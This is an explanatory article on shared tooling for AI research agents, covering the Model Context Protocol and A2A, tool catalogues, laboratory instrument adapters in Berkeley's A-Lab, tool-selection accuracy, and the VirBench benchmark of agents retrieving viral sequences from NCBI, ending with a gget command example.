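# Shared infrastructure for AI research agents: databases, simulators and laboratory instruments

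## What happens when an AI agent calls a scientific tool

A research agent is a language model that pursues a scientific task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. The model only produces text. If a chemist asks for the solubility of a compound, the model can answer from its training, or it can write a request for a separate program to carry out, such as querying a chemical database, running a simulator or sending a command to a balance. Most laboratories still write new software for each project to connect the model to these resources, and that software breaks easily. Alternatively, one group can maintain a shared layer of tools, data access and instrument software that many agents and laboratories use.

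### The path of one request

A tool call is a structured request from a model to a program. It contains a tool name and arguments, and the program returns a result to the model. The tool's schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts and what it returns. A tool usually relies on an adapter, which is code that translates between a common interface and one database, program or device. For equipment, the lowest layer of software is a driver, which turns a command such as "move to 10 mm" into the signals that one make of motor controller accepts.

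Many agents now make their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which a model finds and calls software tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, fixes the format of each step. Imagine a server, meaning a program that offers tools, with a single tool for looking up X-ray absorption edges (the photon energies at which an element abruptly begins to absorb more strongly). The application that runs the model, known as the client, first asks the server for its list of tools. The reply contains an entry like this:

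```json
{
  "name": "xray_edge",
  "description": "Energy of an X-ray absorption edge",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "element": {"type": "string", "description": "Symbol, e.g. Cu"},
      "edge": {"type": "string", "description": "K, L1, L2 or L3"}
    },
    "required": ["element", "edge"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "energy": {"type": "number", "description": "Energy in eV"}
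    },
    "required": ["energy"]
  }
}
```

The client places this entry in the model's context, the text that the model can read while it produces its next output. The model does not normally see the code behind the tool, so a vague description leads to wrong calls even when the code is sound. Suppose the user has asked at what energy to measure copper. The model produces a tool name and two arguments, and the client sends them to the server (a real request also carries a block of metadata with the protocol version and the client's identity):

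```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "xray_edge",
    "arguments": {"element": "Cu", "edge": "K"}
  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments, the adapter turns them into a query in the database's own language, and the database returns a number. The server sends the number back as structured data, `{"energy": 8979}`, usually with a plain-text copy. The client adds the result to the model's context, and the model produces either an answer for the user or the next call. A long research task repeats this loop many times.

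The lookup is a deterministic tool, meaning it gives the same output for the same input and the same state of the data. The model, given the same question twice, may pick a different tool or write different arguments. Moving the lookup into a tool confines that variation to the call the model makes, which a person can inspect afterwards. Some scientific programs, such as simulations that draw random numbers, give a new answer on each run unless the caller fixes the seed, the number from which the random sequence starts.

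MCP distinguishes two kinds of error. A malformed request, or one for a tool that does not exist, produces a protocol error, which models are less likely to be able to fix. A well-formed request with a bad value produces a tool execution error, and clients should pass its text to the model. If the model had written "Copper" where the tool needs a symbol, the server could return an error message with the correct symbol, "Cu", and the model could try again. Good error messages therefore contribute a lot to an agent's reliability, at least where a second try does no harm.

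A schema can require a number and limit its range, but the unit is commonly given in the free-text description, which no validator checks. MCP's own documentation includes an example with two weather tools. One returns text containing 72°F, and the other returns the number 22.5 in a field described as "Temperature in celsius". A model would probably read both correctly, but a program that compared only the numbers would miss the difference in units. In a laboratory, the same mistake could set a heater to the wrong temperature.

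Many scientific jobs also need more than one call. A simulation can run for hours before it yields results, so later calls have to identify the job that the first one started. In the current version of MCP, the server returns a handle, an identifier such as a job number, and the model includes it as an argument in each later call. The maintainers chose this approach when they removed sessions from the protocol in July 2026. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post explains that a handle is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another, while session state is hidden in the connection. However, a model that loses or confuses a handle loses track of the job. For long-running work, an optional extension called Tasks lets the client check the job's progress with the server from time to time.

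### What MCP and Agent2Agent standardise

MCP standardises how a client discovers a server's tools, how it calls them, and the form in which results and errors come back. One benefit of a common protocol is that developers have less connecting code to write. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protocol between agents and instruments, describes this as a reduction from n × m to n + m for n agents and m instruments. Five agents that each need a separate link to twenty instruments require a hundred links, but if all of them use one protocol, twenty-five pieces of code are enough. This saving depends on the protocol covering what the resources need.

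According to Berkeley Lab, Damian Guenzing, a postdoc at its synchrotron X-ray source, used MCP to connect three modules to the laboratory's in-house portal for language models. The first looks up X-ray data and does quick calculations with them, the second contains information about his beamline (the experimental station where the X-rays arrive), and the third connects to the supercomputing centre NERSC. He can ask whether a measurement is feasible at the beamline and whether the supercomputer is up, then run a calculation on it. The setup took him about a week of intermittent work. This is one user's account and includes no error rates. None of the modules, as he describes them, moves anything at the beamline.

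MCP leaves the scientific content of a call to whoever writes the tool. Gao, Zhu and Zitnik (2025), in *From Models to Scientists*, point out that the protocol does not prescribe how an agent should coordinate several tools, interpret their outputs or handle a field's specialised data formats. They have an interest in saying so, because they build a catalogue of scientific tools meant to supply what MCP leaves out, but the specification supports their claim.

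Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded the foundation, which Model Context Protocol (2025) describes as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, a host of many open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets and new member projects. MCP's maintainers make the technical decisions, and under the Model Context Protocol governance rules a few lead maintainers have the last word. The current version of MCP is named by its date, 2026-07-28. The Model Context Protocol roadmap sets the next release for 30 March 2027, after an earlier target of December 2026. A laboratory that builds on MCP depends on a neutral legal owner and a small technical leadership. It should also expect to rewrite some code, since the July release broke older code that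 relied on sessions.

Agent2Agent (A2A) instead covers exchanges in which one agent hands work to another. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card and submits a task, which moves through defined states such as "submitted", "working", "input required" and "completed". Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026 and that the project moved to the same foundation as MCP on 17 August 2026. More than 150 organisations back A2A. The foundation lists production uses in phones, cloud platforms, finance, supply chains and company IT, but none in laboratories.

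Protein folding shows how MCP and A2A differ in practice. With MCP, an agent calls a particular structure predictor and supplies its arguments. With A2A, it can hand a protein sequence to FoldRun, an agent that Google presents in *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents*. FoldRun picks one of three prediction programs (AlphaFold 2, OpenFold 3 or Boltz-2) to suit the molecule and adjusts the parameters based on the prediction's confidence. Google's post is promotional and gives no measurements. Delegating the task is convenient, but it leaves the scientific choice of program to the second agent. A2A does not describe what that agent does internally, so the first agent learns which program produced the structure only if the second reports it.

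### Databases, simulators and instruments

A model calls every tool in the same way, by sending a name and some arguments and receiving a result. The consequences differ greatly depending on whether the call reaches a database, a simulator or a laboratory instrument.

Querying a database doesn't change the data. If the reply gets lost, the agent can send the query again, which takes a fraction of a second of computing and puts a little load on the server. A wrong query wastes about as little, provided somebody notices the mistake.

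A large simulation can occupy a computing cluster for days and use up part of a project's allocation. If an agent resubmits a job because the confirmation never arrived, the project may be charged twice. Apart from the charge and some files, a simulation has no lasting effects, and the user can cancel the job or discard its output.

Laboratory instruments change physical matter. According to Zhu and colleagues, they differ from other tools in that their operations consume reagents and irreplaceable samples, take minutes to hours, need exclusive access while they run, and can injure people or destroy equipment. Consider a pipetting robot with a tool that adds 50 microlitres of acid to a well. If the robot adds the acid but the reply gets lost, a second call brings the total to 100 microlitres, and another call can't remove the excess. Whether a command is safe to repeat depends largely on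 how the tool's author has framed it. "Move the stage to 10 mm" is safe to repeat, but repeating "move the stage by 10 mm" moves the stage a further 10 mm.

The harm a tool call can do depends more on the operation than on the machine. Reading an oven's temperature is as harmless as querying a database, but a carelessly designed database tool can delete records. Measurements can also alter what they measure. For example, light bleaches fluorescent dyes under a microscope, and X-rays damage biological samples.

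MCP has a rough vocabulary for such differences. A tool's developer can attach four true-or-false hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. If none are set, a client should assume the riskier value for each. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on these hints, a server can claim that a tool only reads and still delete files, so anyone who needs a guarantee has to use a mechanism that blocks the action.

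The hints contrast "destructive" changes with "additive" ones, and the post advises tool authors to mark additive operations as non-destructive. That makes sense for files, where a user can delete what a program has added, but in the laboratory, adding the acid to the well is permanent. An author who followed the advice literally would label the pipetting tool as non-destructive, and a client might then run it without a warning.

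A tool developer can add fields to an MCP schema for the unit or the measurement error, but MCP gives such fields no common meaning, so each developer invents their own and no client can rely on them. Zhu and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that a schema cannot express the properties that matter for an instrument, such as exclusive use, calibration and uncertainty. Several groups are trying to solve it. Zhu and colleagues proposed the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) in June 2026, when nobody had yet implemented it. In August, Anthropic and the research campus HHMI Janelia previewed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for device drivers. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the Science Context Protocol (SCP), which connects tools and instruments through a hub.

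### Early systems

Software was controlling laboratory equipment long before language models could. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) writes that an AI system first controlled instruments directly in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. King's group later built Adam, a robotic system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for drug discovery and used the results of each round to choose which compounds to test next.

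King regards Eve as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiment and automated equipment carries it out. The definition requires this closed loop, so a robot that works through a fixed list of samples is ordinary automation, however fast it is. A research agent that only queries databases and runs code is not a self-driving laboratory either. The software need not include a language model. In 2020, an optimisation algorithm chose the roughly 700 photocatalyst experiments that a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran in eight days.

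Language models entered this field in 2023 with Coscientist and ChemCrow, both built on GPT-4, which is now many generations old. Coscientist combined internet search, retrieval of technical documentation, code generation and laboratory automation to plan and carry out palladium-catalysed cross-coupling reactions, a standard way of joining two carbon fragments. To operate an unfamiliar instrument, the model had to read the vendor's documentation during the task and write code from it. Zhu and colleagues observe that this makes the result depend on the quality of the documentation. ChemCrow's developers instead gave the model 18 expert-designed tools for searching the literature, checking safety and planning syntheses backwards from the target molecule, and integrated each tool by hand.

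## One-off pipelines and shared tool catalogues

ChemCrow's developers connected each of their 18 tools by hand, and many later research agents started the same way. The result is a one-off pipeline, code that connects one agent to one set of resources for one project. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes "works-once" pipelines, which succeed in a demonstration but are hard for other groups to inspect, repeat or build on.

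### Brittleness and weak reasoning

A connection is brittle if a small change outside the scientific task can break it. For example, if a chemical database renames a field from "mol_weight" to "molecular_weight", an adapter that still uses the old name will return nothing when an agent requests a candidate drug's weight. Weak reasoning is a separate problem, in which the agent might request the weight of the wrong compound and get a useless result even if the adapter works perfectly.

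Having a competent person try the same task through the same interface can show whether the model or the interface is at fault. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with more than 300 tools, many of them in simulated messaging, shopping and share-trading apps. Three volunteers, who had the same documentation as the models and typed their tool calls by hand, completed 94% of the 47 tasks. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55%, so most of the models' failures came from the models and not the interface. Models often paid for everything in a shopping basket without checking whether an earlier session had left items in it, and GPT-5 tended to give up after errors that a retry would have fixed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones probably do better.

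Zhang and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck for research agents is now a lack of software that agents can use reliably, rather than the model alone. Several of them work for DP Technology, the company behind the Bohrium platform, so they have a commercial interest in this view. The ComplexMCP result counts against a strong version of their argument, since the best model failed nearly half the tasks with an interface that people could use without much trouble.

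Still, brittleness is a problem, partly because interfaces change without the consent of the people who depend on them. A database's maintainers rename a field, an instrument maker updates a device's software, or a protocol drops a feature, as MCP did with sessions in July 2026. Even an improvement can break adapters whose authors have moved on to other work.

Unwritten conventions cause errors that are harder to notice, because the tool still returns a plausible answer. *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its own catalogue of scientific tools, in which a statistical tool compared the severity of adverse events between the groups in a trial of the BCG vaccine in healthcare workers. The odds ratio is either 1.53 or its reciprocal, 0.65, depending on which group serves as the baseline. An agent that assumed the wrong baseline would report that vaccination was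 associated with milder adverse events, when the data point to more severe ones.

Hand-written adapters often depend on undocumented knowledge. An adapter for a balance might wait two seconds before it reads the weight, because its author once found that the reading needs that long to settle. If the author leaves without writing down the reason, the next programmer may remove the pause to save time. Jiang, Lou and colleagues (2025) observe in *SCP* that most agent systems are specific to one laboratory or platform, so few people elsewhere could take over the code.

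### The adapters in Berkeley's A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automatically mixes powders, heats them and examines the products with X-ray diffraction. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lab processed more than 3,500 samples in about a year and a half. Other chemists have disputed claims that it made new compounds. The lab's control software, also called AlabOS, illustrates how much work it takes to connect a real laboratory.

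AlabOS lists 28 devices of 16 types and has one adapter, a Python class, for each type, so the four box furnaces share an adapter. Seven of the 28 entries, across four types, have no machine for the software to control. One of these only counts clean sample holders and alerts the staff when they run out. The other 21 devices, of 12 types, communicate in many different ways. The balance answers web requests, the box furnaces use an industrial protocol called Modbus over a serial cable, and the diffractometer exchanges messages through a network socket. Four of the types, including a shaker and a gripper for putting on caps, run on Arduinos, which are cheap circuit boards popular for home-made devices.

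The adapters keep these differences out of the rest of the software. The heating procedure contains a command to heat, and the furnace's adapter turns it into Modbus messages. A different furnace would need a new adapter, but the heating procedure could stay largely the same. AlabOS also accepts experiments from people and AI agents in a single format, which makes it a shared layer within one laboratory.

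Ten agents that each use all 28 devices need 10 × 28 = 280 separate links without a common interface, or 10 + 28 = 38 connections with one. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of sharing, because devices of the same type can use the same code even in a one-off pipeline. Counting the 16 device types instead is fairer, and gives 10 × 16 = 160 links against 10 + 16 = 26 connections.

The calculation also assumes that every connection takes the same amount of work. A shared adapter usually takes more, because its author has to document it, test it and allow for uses that other people will think of. If it takes c times as much work as a private link, sharing saves work for n agents and m devices when n + cm is less than nm. With ten agents and 28 devices, this holds if c is below about 9.6. With two agents the limit falls to about 1.9, and with one agent sharing saves work only if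 a shared adapter takes less work than a private link. A laboratory that expects to use only one agent on one project can therefore be right to write a one-off pipeline.

### Reliability over many steps

Unreliable connections cause more failed runs as tasks get longer. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a twenty-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 98% to 99.9% raises the chance of success from about 67% to about 98%.

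This assumes that the agent can't recover from errors, but often it can. If the agent notices every failure and can safely retry the step once with the same chance of success, each step's reliability rises from 98% to 99.96%, and the whole task succeeds more than 99% of the time. A second try will fix a dropped connection but not a renamed field, which causes the same failure every time. In a laboratory, a second try may also spoil the sample.

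Errors are also often not independent. If a database is down 2% of the time, it will usually be up or down for all twenty queries of a short task. The task then succeeds about 98% of the time, rather than the 67% expected if each query failed independently.

The A-Lab's records allow a rough check on real equipment. Fei and colleagues counted how often each kind of task ran into an error and how often the error ended the task:

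| Task | Number of tasks | With any error | Ended by an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing and mixing powders | 333 | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| Heating in a box furnace | 403 | 4.96% | 4.22% |
| Grinding and recovering the powder | 2,818 | 4.19% | 0.99% |
| X-ray diffraction | 2,658 | 4.74% | 1.20% |
| Final storage | 2,574 | 0.12% | 0.04% |

If the errors were independent, a sample would get through all five tasks without any error about 86% of the time, and without a task-ending error about 93% of the time. (In practice, one failed mixing task can affect up to 16 samples.) Error recovery accounts for the difference between the two rates, and often involved AlabOS notifying a person, who stepped in. Powder recovery and diffraction have 15 and 11 error-handling routines, and about three quarters of their errors were recoverable. Heating has two routines and recovered from 15% of its errors, while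 powder mixing has one and recovered from none. These tasks follow fixed code, so a language model's reasoning did not cause the failures. Fei and colleagues attribute some of them to worn-out hardware and to communication faults that had not appeared in testing.

### Protocols, catalogues and hosted platforms

A shared layer can be a protocol, a catalogue or a hosted platform. A protocol such as MCP defines how programs exchange messages, and others supply the tools. A catalogue is a collection of tools that a group has adapted to a common format and, ideally, tested. A hosted platform also runs the tools on its operator's computers, keeps the records and usually charges users. If support ends, users of a protocol can keep running their old code for a while, and users of an open-source catalogue keep a copy whose adapters gradually stop working. Users of a hosted platform can lose both the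 tools and their records.

In the Science Context Protocol (SCP), each laboratory or computing centre runs a server that registers its tools, data and instruments with a central hub. For example, a biologist might ask for the best way to synthesise a compound and measure its activity. The hub uses AI models to draft several plans, ranks them, and presents the best ones with rough estimates of time, cost and experimental risk. Once the biologist or an agent chooses a plan, the hub turns it into a graph of steps, each with its tool, inputs and dependencies, and sends each step to the right server.

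SCP also gives each experiment a lasting identifier, which MCP doesn't. A simulation in one city and a robot's measurements in another can therefore be stored in the same record. The disadvantage is that every site depends on the hub, although a server can register with more than one hub. Jiang and colleagues report that the platform they built on SCP offers more than 1,600 tools.

ToolUniverse, from Marinka Zitnik's group at Harvard, is an open-source catalogue of tools that agents can reach through MCP. Gao and colleagues reported more than 600 tools in October 2025, and by 7 July 2026 it had 2,777. Before a tool enters the catalogue, software tests it on sample inputs and an expert reviews it. For a government database, the expert only checks that ToolUniverse returns the same records as the source. For a calculator the group wrote itself, experts review examples of its inputs and outputs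 in full.

The number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do. Datasets account for 2,421 of the 2,777 tools (87%), and a single database can supply many tools. Open Targets, for instance, has separate tools for a gene's associated diseases, its drugs and its importance to cancer cells. Another 179 tools concern scientific software packages, and the examples Gao and colleagues list return information about a package, such as how to install it. Only four tools fall under "automation", and the three named examples load AI models rather than operate laboratory machines.

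ToolUniverse seems to help agents answer questions that depend on databases. Gao and colleagues gave two agents questions from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, with and without the catalogue. On 60 questions about biomedical databases, an agent with Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 56.7% to 78.3%, and one with GPT-5.5 improved from 81.1% to 92.8%. On 70 questions about DNA and protein sequences, where both agents already scored above 90%, the gains were about five points. ToolUniverse's developers ran this test, and they gave the GPT-5.5 agent an instruction about tool use along with the tools, so part of its improvement may come from the instruction.

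Bohrium is a hosted platform, and SciMaster is the software that plans and runs long tasks on it. Bohrium combines a searchable collection of papers and patents, a service that sends calculations to cloud machines or supercomputers, and UniLabOS, which controls laboratory equipment. It records what each run did and what it cost, and it charges for some services by use or by subscription. Zhang and colleagues present eleven agents on the platform and claim that these shorten scientific work by orders of magnitude, but they are developers describing their own product.

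### How an agent finds a tool among hundreds

Every tool description takes up space in the model's context, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The descriptions of the 300-odd tools in ComplexMCP take up about 30,000 tokens. The agent sends them again at every turn, so a task with 11 rounds of tool calls uses about 360,000 tokens on descriptions alone, although model providers charge less for repeated text. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case in which only 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. At these two rates, all of ToolUniverse would take up roughly 260,000 to 2.6 million tokens.

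With large catalogues, the model therefore searches for tools before calling them. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes a design that gives the model two functions instead of the catalogue. The first takes a description of the tool required and returns the best matches, and the second calls the selected tool. The model can search again at any point in the task.

ToolUniverse offers three kinds of search. Keyword search scores each tool by the words it shares with the request, giving more weight to rare words and to words in the tool's name. It is fast, but it may miss a tool for "affinity prediction" when the request is about how tightly a drug binds to a protein. Embedding search deals with this by using a model to turn the request and each tool description into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then returns the tools whose vectors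 point in the direction closest to the request's. For vague or multi-step requests, a language model can read the candidate descriptions and work out which tools the task needs. This takes more computing, and the candidates have to fit into the model's context.

A request for tools at the start of a task can't cover needs that only appear later. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, a paper from October 2026, the agent can describe a missing capability partway through the task, giving its goal, the inputs it has, the output it needs and the field. If the agent repeats a search, the program leaves out the tools the agent already has and offers the next best ones.

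### Accuracy and the number of tools

Adding tools tends to make it harder for a model to choose the right one, but how much harder depends on the model and the test. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites performance losses of 7% to 85% as catalogues grow. Li and colleagues added irrelevant tools until the models had the full set of more than 300. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got markedly worse, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found only a slight overall decline for three models from 2025.

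In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), agents that operate a computer were less accurate on tasks for which many tools were available because those tasks were harder, not because of the number of tools. Agents that worked through the screen alone, without those tools, also did worse on them.

Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether to show the model a short list of tools or all of them. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to decide how many tools to show for each request. On a set of 370 tools, its lists averaged about seven tools and contained the right one 90.3% of the time, almost as often as lists of 50 (90.8%). A random list of 50 would contain the right tool 13.5% of the time, and a random list of seven about 2%. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the list length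 varied by request, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools.

Li and colleagues found that the models they tested did best when given all the tools at once. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55.3% of the tasks this way, 36.9% when it searched for tools as it worked, and about 28% when it started with a fixed list of 60. Claude Opus 4 also did best with the full set.

The two results are compatible, because each request in the first study had exactly one right tool, while a ComplexMCP task can require more than 30. To send a message, an agent may first have to unblock the contact, and a search for "send message" may not return the unblocking tool. Laboratory work has many such dependencies. In the A-Lab, a furnace must open its door and a robot arm must load the samples before heating can start. The search in ComplexMCP also relied on a small embedding model, and a better one might narrow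 the gap.

Having similar tools in a catalogue may do more harm than having many tools. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) attributes the drop in accuracy when agents choose among many skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) mainly to options that are easy to confuse. The 100-tool test set in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes near-duplicates, such as one tool that searches emails and another that searches email IDs, as well as tools that the agent can't use yet because it lacks an input.

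Scientific catalogues have near-duplicates as well. Two of the roughly 130 research skills in ToolUniverse, "pharmacovigilance" and "adverse-event-detection", search the same US reporting database for drug side effects, using the same statistics. Merging them would probably make the catalogue easier to use. The evidence for research agents is indirect, though, because most of these experiments used general-purpose tools rather than scientific ones.

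### The argument for sharing

The first premise of the argument for a shared layer is that many groups need the same resources. This is true of public databases. Everyone who uses ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, queries the same service, so one adapter can serve them all. The premise is less true of instruments, since the adapter for the A-Lab's Arduino shaker is of no use to a laboratory that hasn't built the same shaker. Even standard equipment can need local code. The A-Lab has two robot arms of the same model, one for the furnaces and one for the measuring instruments, and AlabOS has a separate adapter for each.

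The second premise is that one shared connection takes less work than the private ones it replaces. Even with a common interface, somebody has to write an adapter for every type of device. Language models are reducing this work. ToolUniverse, for example, has a module that drafts a new tool from a description, tests it and revises it before a human expert reviews it. But language models also make one-off pipelines easier to build. If an agent can write a working adapter in minutes, sharing saves little programming, and its main advantage is that one group can test the adapter properly and repair it when something changes.

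Sharing should also make connections more reliable, because a fault that one user reports can be fixed for everyone. This is consistent with results from the A-Lab, where the tasks with the most error-handling routines recovered from the largest share of their errors. But a shared fault also affects every user. If ten groups use the same faulty unit converter, their results will agree with each other and still be wrong. If each group had written its own, a mistake in one would affect only that group's results, and comparing them with the others might expose it. Numbered releases and logs of tool calls, both of which ToolUniverse supports, help a group find which of its results are affected. A second, independent program is a useful check on important calculations.

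Finally, users have to agree on an interface, and several are already competing. Besides MCP and SCP, there are the proposed Lab Agent Protocol, the Model Hardware Standard and SiLA 2, an older standard for laboratory devices. If each of the 28 devices had to support three standards, the number of connections would rise from 38 to 10 + 84 = 94, still far below 280. Writing a bridge between each pair of standards instead would add only three pieces of code to the original 38. ToolUniverse does something similar when it loads an MCP server's tools into its own format. However, a bridge can lose information. For example, an ordinary MCP client has no standard place for SCP's experiment identifier.

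On balance, there is a strong argument for shared catalogues of public databases and widely used software. Laboratories with custom-built instruments can share a format and some example code, but they will still have to write many of the adapters themselves.

### Who pays for upkeep

A shared catalogue saves its users work, but someone has to maintain it, and each user has a reason to leave that to others. ToolUniverse relies on many grants and awards, from funders including the US National Science Foundation, the health research agency ARPA-H, the Gates Foundation and drug companies such as AstraZeneca and Pfizer. Research grants usually run for a few years and tend to go to new work more than repairs. ToolUniverse has 2,777 tools, so if one in a hundred broke each month, the team would have about 28 to fix. Bohrium's charges bring in money as long as people use the platform, but its users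 then depend on one company's prices and survival.

Governments already pay for many scientific databases and supercomputers, and they could also pay for the software that connects agents to them. The US Department of Energy was the main funder of AlabOS. In November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools in one platform. The order couldn't appropriate money, but in July 2025 Congress had set aside $150 million to prepare the department's data for AI, start building scientific models and share them through an American Science Cloud. A single appropriation can help build a platform, but the adapters will need repairs for as long as the databases and instruments they connect to keep changing.

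## Reliable access to scientific databases

Even a well-maintained adapter for a public database can only request what the database's owner lets programs request. Many scientific databases were developed around a web page where a person picks filters from menus, and their interfaces for programs offer less than the web page does.

The most detailed evidence concerns NCBI Virus, a web portal run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). Virologists use it to gather viral genome sequences for tracking outbreaks and designing diagnostic tests. The portal draws on several collections, including GenBank, which holds all the sequences that laboratories submit, and RefSeq, a smaller set of annotated reference sequences. Each record combines a sequence with metadata such as the host and the place and date of collection.

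### Why databases built for browsers are hard for agents

A program reaches these collections through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of requests that a server accepts from other software. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) compares NCBI's APIs with its web page. Both can filter by virus, host, place and earliest release date, but only the web page can filter by latest release date, collection date, sequence length, protein or the submitter's country. A program that needs one of these filters has to download a larger set and filter it afterwards. For SARS-CoV-2 sequences released in 2025 that include the surface glycoprotein, the web page returns 115,987 records (3.59 GB), while NCBI's command-line program downloads 9,192,765 records (284 GB), nearly 99% of which the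 user has to discard.

Large results also arrive in pages of up to 1,000 records. Influenza A has more than 1.5 million records, so a full listing takes over 1,500 requests. If each request had a 99.9% chance of succeeding, a program that never retried would have only about a 22% chance of completing all 1,500. A download that stops partway leaves a file that looks much like a complete one.

The metadata are inconsistent too. Three influenza A records from Korea have an empty location field and only "Asia" in the region field. The country appears in the virus's name, as in A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2), so a program that checks only the location field misses them. The web page moves the start of a date range by one day and leaves out the last day, so a user who wants all of 2025 has to enter 2 January 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its protein filter is case-sensitive, and for one HIV-1 query it found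 274 records where a less strict search found 309. In a June 2026 post for Anthropic, Luebbert, who co-wrote the preprint, reports that virology laboratories share long lists of filter settings for people to enter by hand.

One genome can have several identifiers. The SARS-CoV-2 reference genome is NC_045512.2 in RefSeq and MN908947.3 in GenBank, where the digit after the dot is the record's version. An agent that combines the two collections without noticing the duplicate will count this genome twice. Laboratories also keep submitting sequences, so the same query can return more records next month even if no one has made an error.

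### VirBench

Nasri and colleagues built VirBench, a set of 120 queries about 40 pathogens, to measure how well agents handle these problems. A diagnostics team in co-author Pardis Sabeti's laboratory contributed 58 of the queries from its own work. Each query combines one to nine filters, with a median of six, and asks for the number of matching sequences. The researchers found the correct answers by running every query by hand on the NCBI Virus web page. The answers range from 0 to 3,226, with a median of 22. All queries except three that look up particular records have a release-date cutoff, so that new sequences don't change the answers.

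The researchers tested six agents. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5.5 each had web search and a tool for running Python code. The other two, Biomni and Edison Analysis, are ready-made research agents, and Biomni ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent received each query three times, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected number exactly.

Mean accuracy ranged from 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, to 91.3% for GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4's typical error (a geometric average) was about 45 sequences, twice the median answer. The agents without a special tool did much worse once a query had more than three or four filters. They returned too few records when they stopped partway through the pages, and too many when they applied a filter wrongly. Some errors came from NCBI's servers, where certain filters temporarily failed for mpox and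 HIV-1. The test's time limit may also have contributed. Each piece of code that the Claude and GPT models ran had two minutes to finish, which is probably too short to page through a very large set of virus records.

Asking the same question again exposes only some of these errors. Nasri and colleagues measured stability as 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ is the mean of an agent's three counts and σ is their standard deviation. Three identical counts score 1, even if they are wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 even though about 9% of its answers were wrong, so it mostly repeated its mistakes.

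VirBench's scoring is somewhat generous. It compares only counts, so an agent that missed ten sequences and included ten wrong ones would pass. The analysis also excludes runs that crashed or gave no readable number, unless a rerun succeeded. This removed 16 of GPT-5.5's 360 runs, and counting them as wrong would lower its accuracy to about 87%.

### How missing sequences changed the date of an outbreak

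One VirBench query asks for Zaire ebolavirus sequences collected from people in Africa between 1 January and 20 June 2014. The sequences must have at least 15,200 bases and at most 1,900 ambiguous characters, and must not come from virus first grown in a laboratory. The correct number of sequences is 266. According to Luebbert, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 sequences (40% of the correct number) in one run, 15 (6%) in the next and 5 (2%) in the third, from identical prompts. These results give a stability of about 0.48.

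Those months cover the early part of the West African Ebola epidemic, and virologists can use the sequences to estimate when it began. The virus accumulates mutations at a roughly steady rate, so they can estimate how long ago genomes diverged from their differences and collection dates. Software arranges the genomes in a family tree and estimates the date of its root, the most recent common ancestor of all the samples. If the samples include the earliest branches, this date should be close to the start of the outbreak.

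The manually retrieved sequences gave a date in January 2014, which agrees with earlier studies. One of the two smallest sets gave 1922, an error that any virologist would notice. The set of 106 was more dangerous because its tree looked plausible. It contained no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic started, and the remaining samples share a more recent ancestor, so its estimated date was April 2014. A health agency that relied on this tree would think the virus had started spreading about three months later than it did, and might look for the origin in the wrong country.

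Luebbert's team also mapped known mutations in the parts of the Ebola surface protein that two antibody treatments bind to. The agent's first run came close to the manual result, the second missed most of the mutated positions, and the third highlighted different ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least accurate of the six agents, so these examples are better evidence of how much damage a retrieval error can do than of how often current models make one.

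### What gget virus does

Nasri and colleagues wrote gget virus to carry out the whole retrieval in fixed code. It is part of gget, an open-source package for querying genomic databases, and it reduces the Ebola query to one command:

```
gget virus 3052462 --host human --geographic_location Africa \
  --min_collection_date 2014-01-01 --max_collection_date 2014-06-20 \
  --min_seq_length 15200 --max_ambiguous_chars 1900 \
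  --lab_passaged false
```

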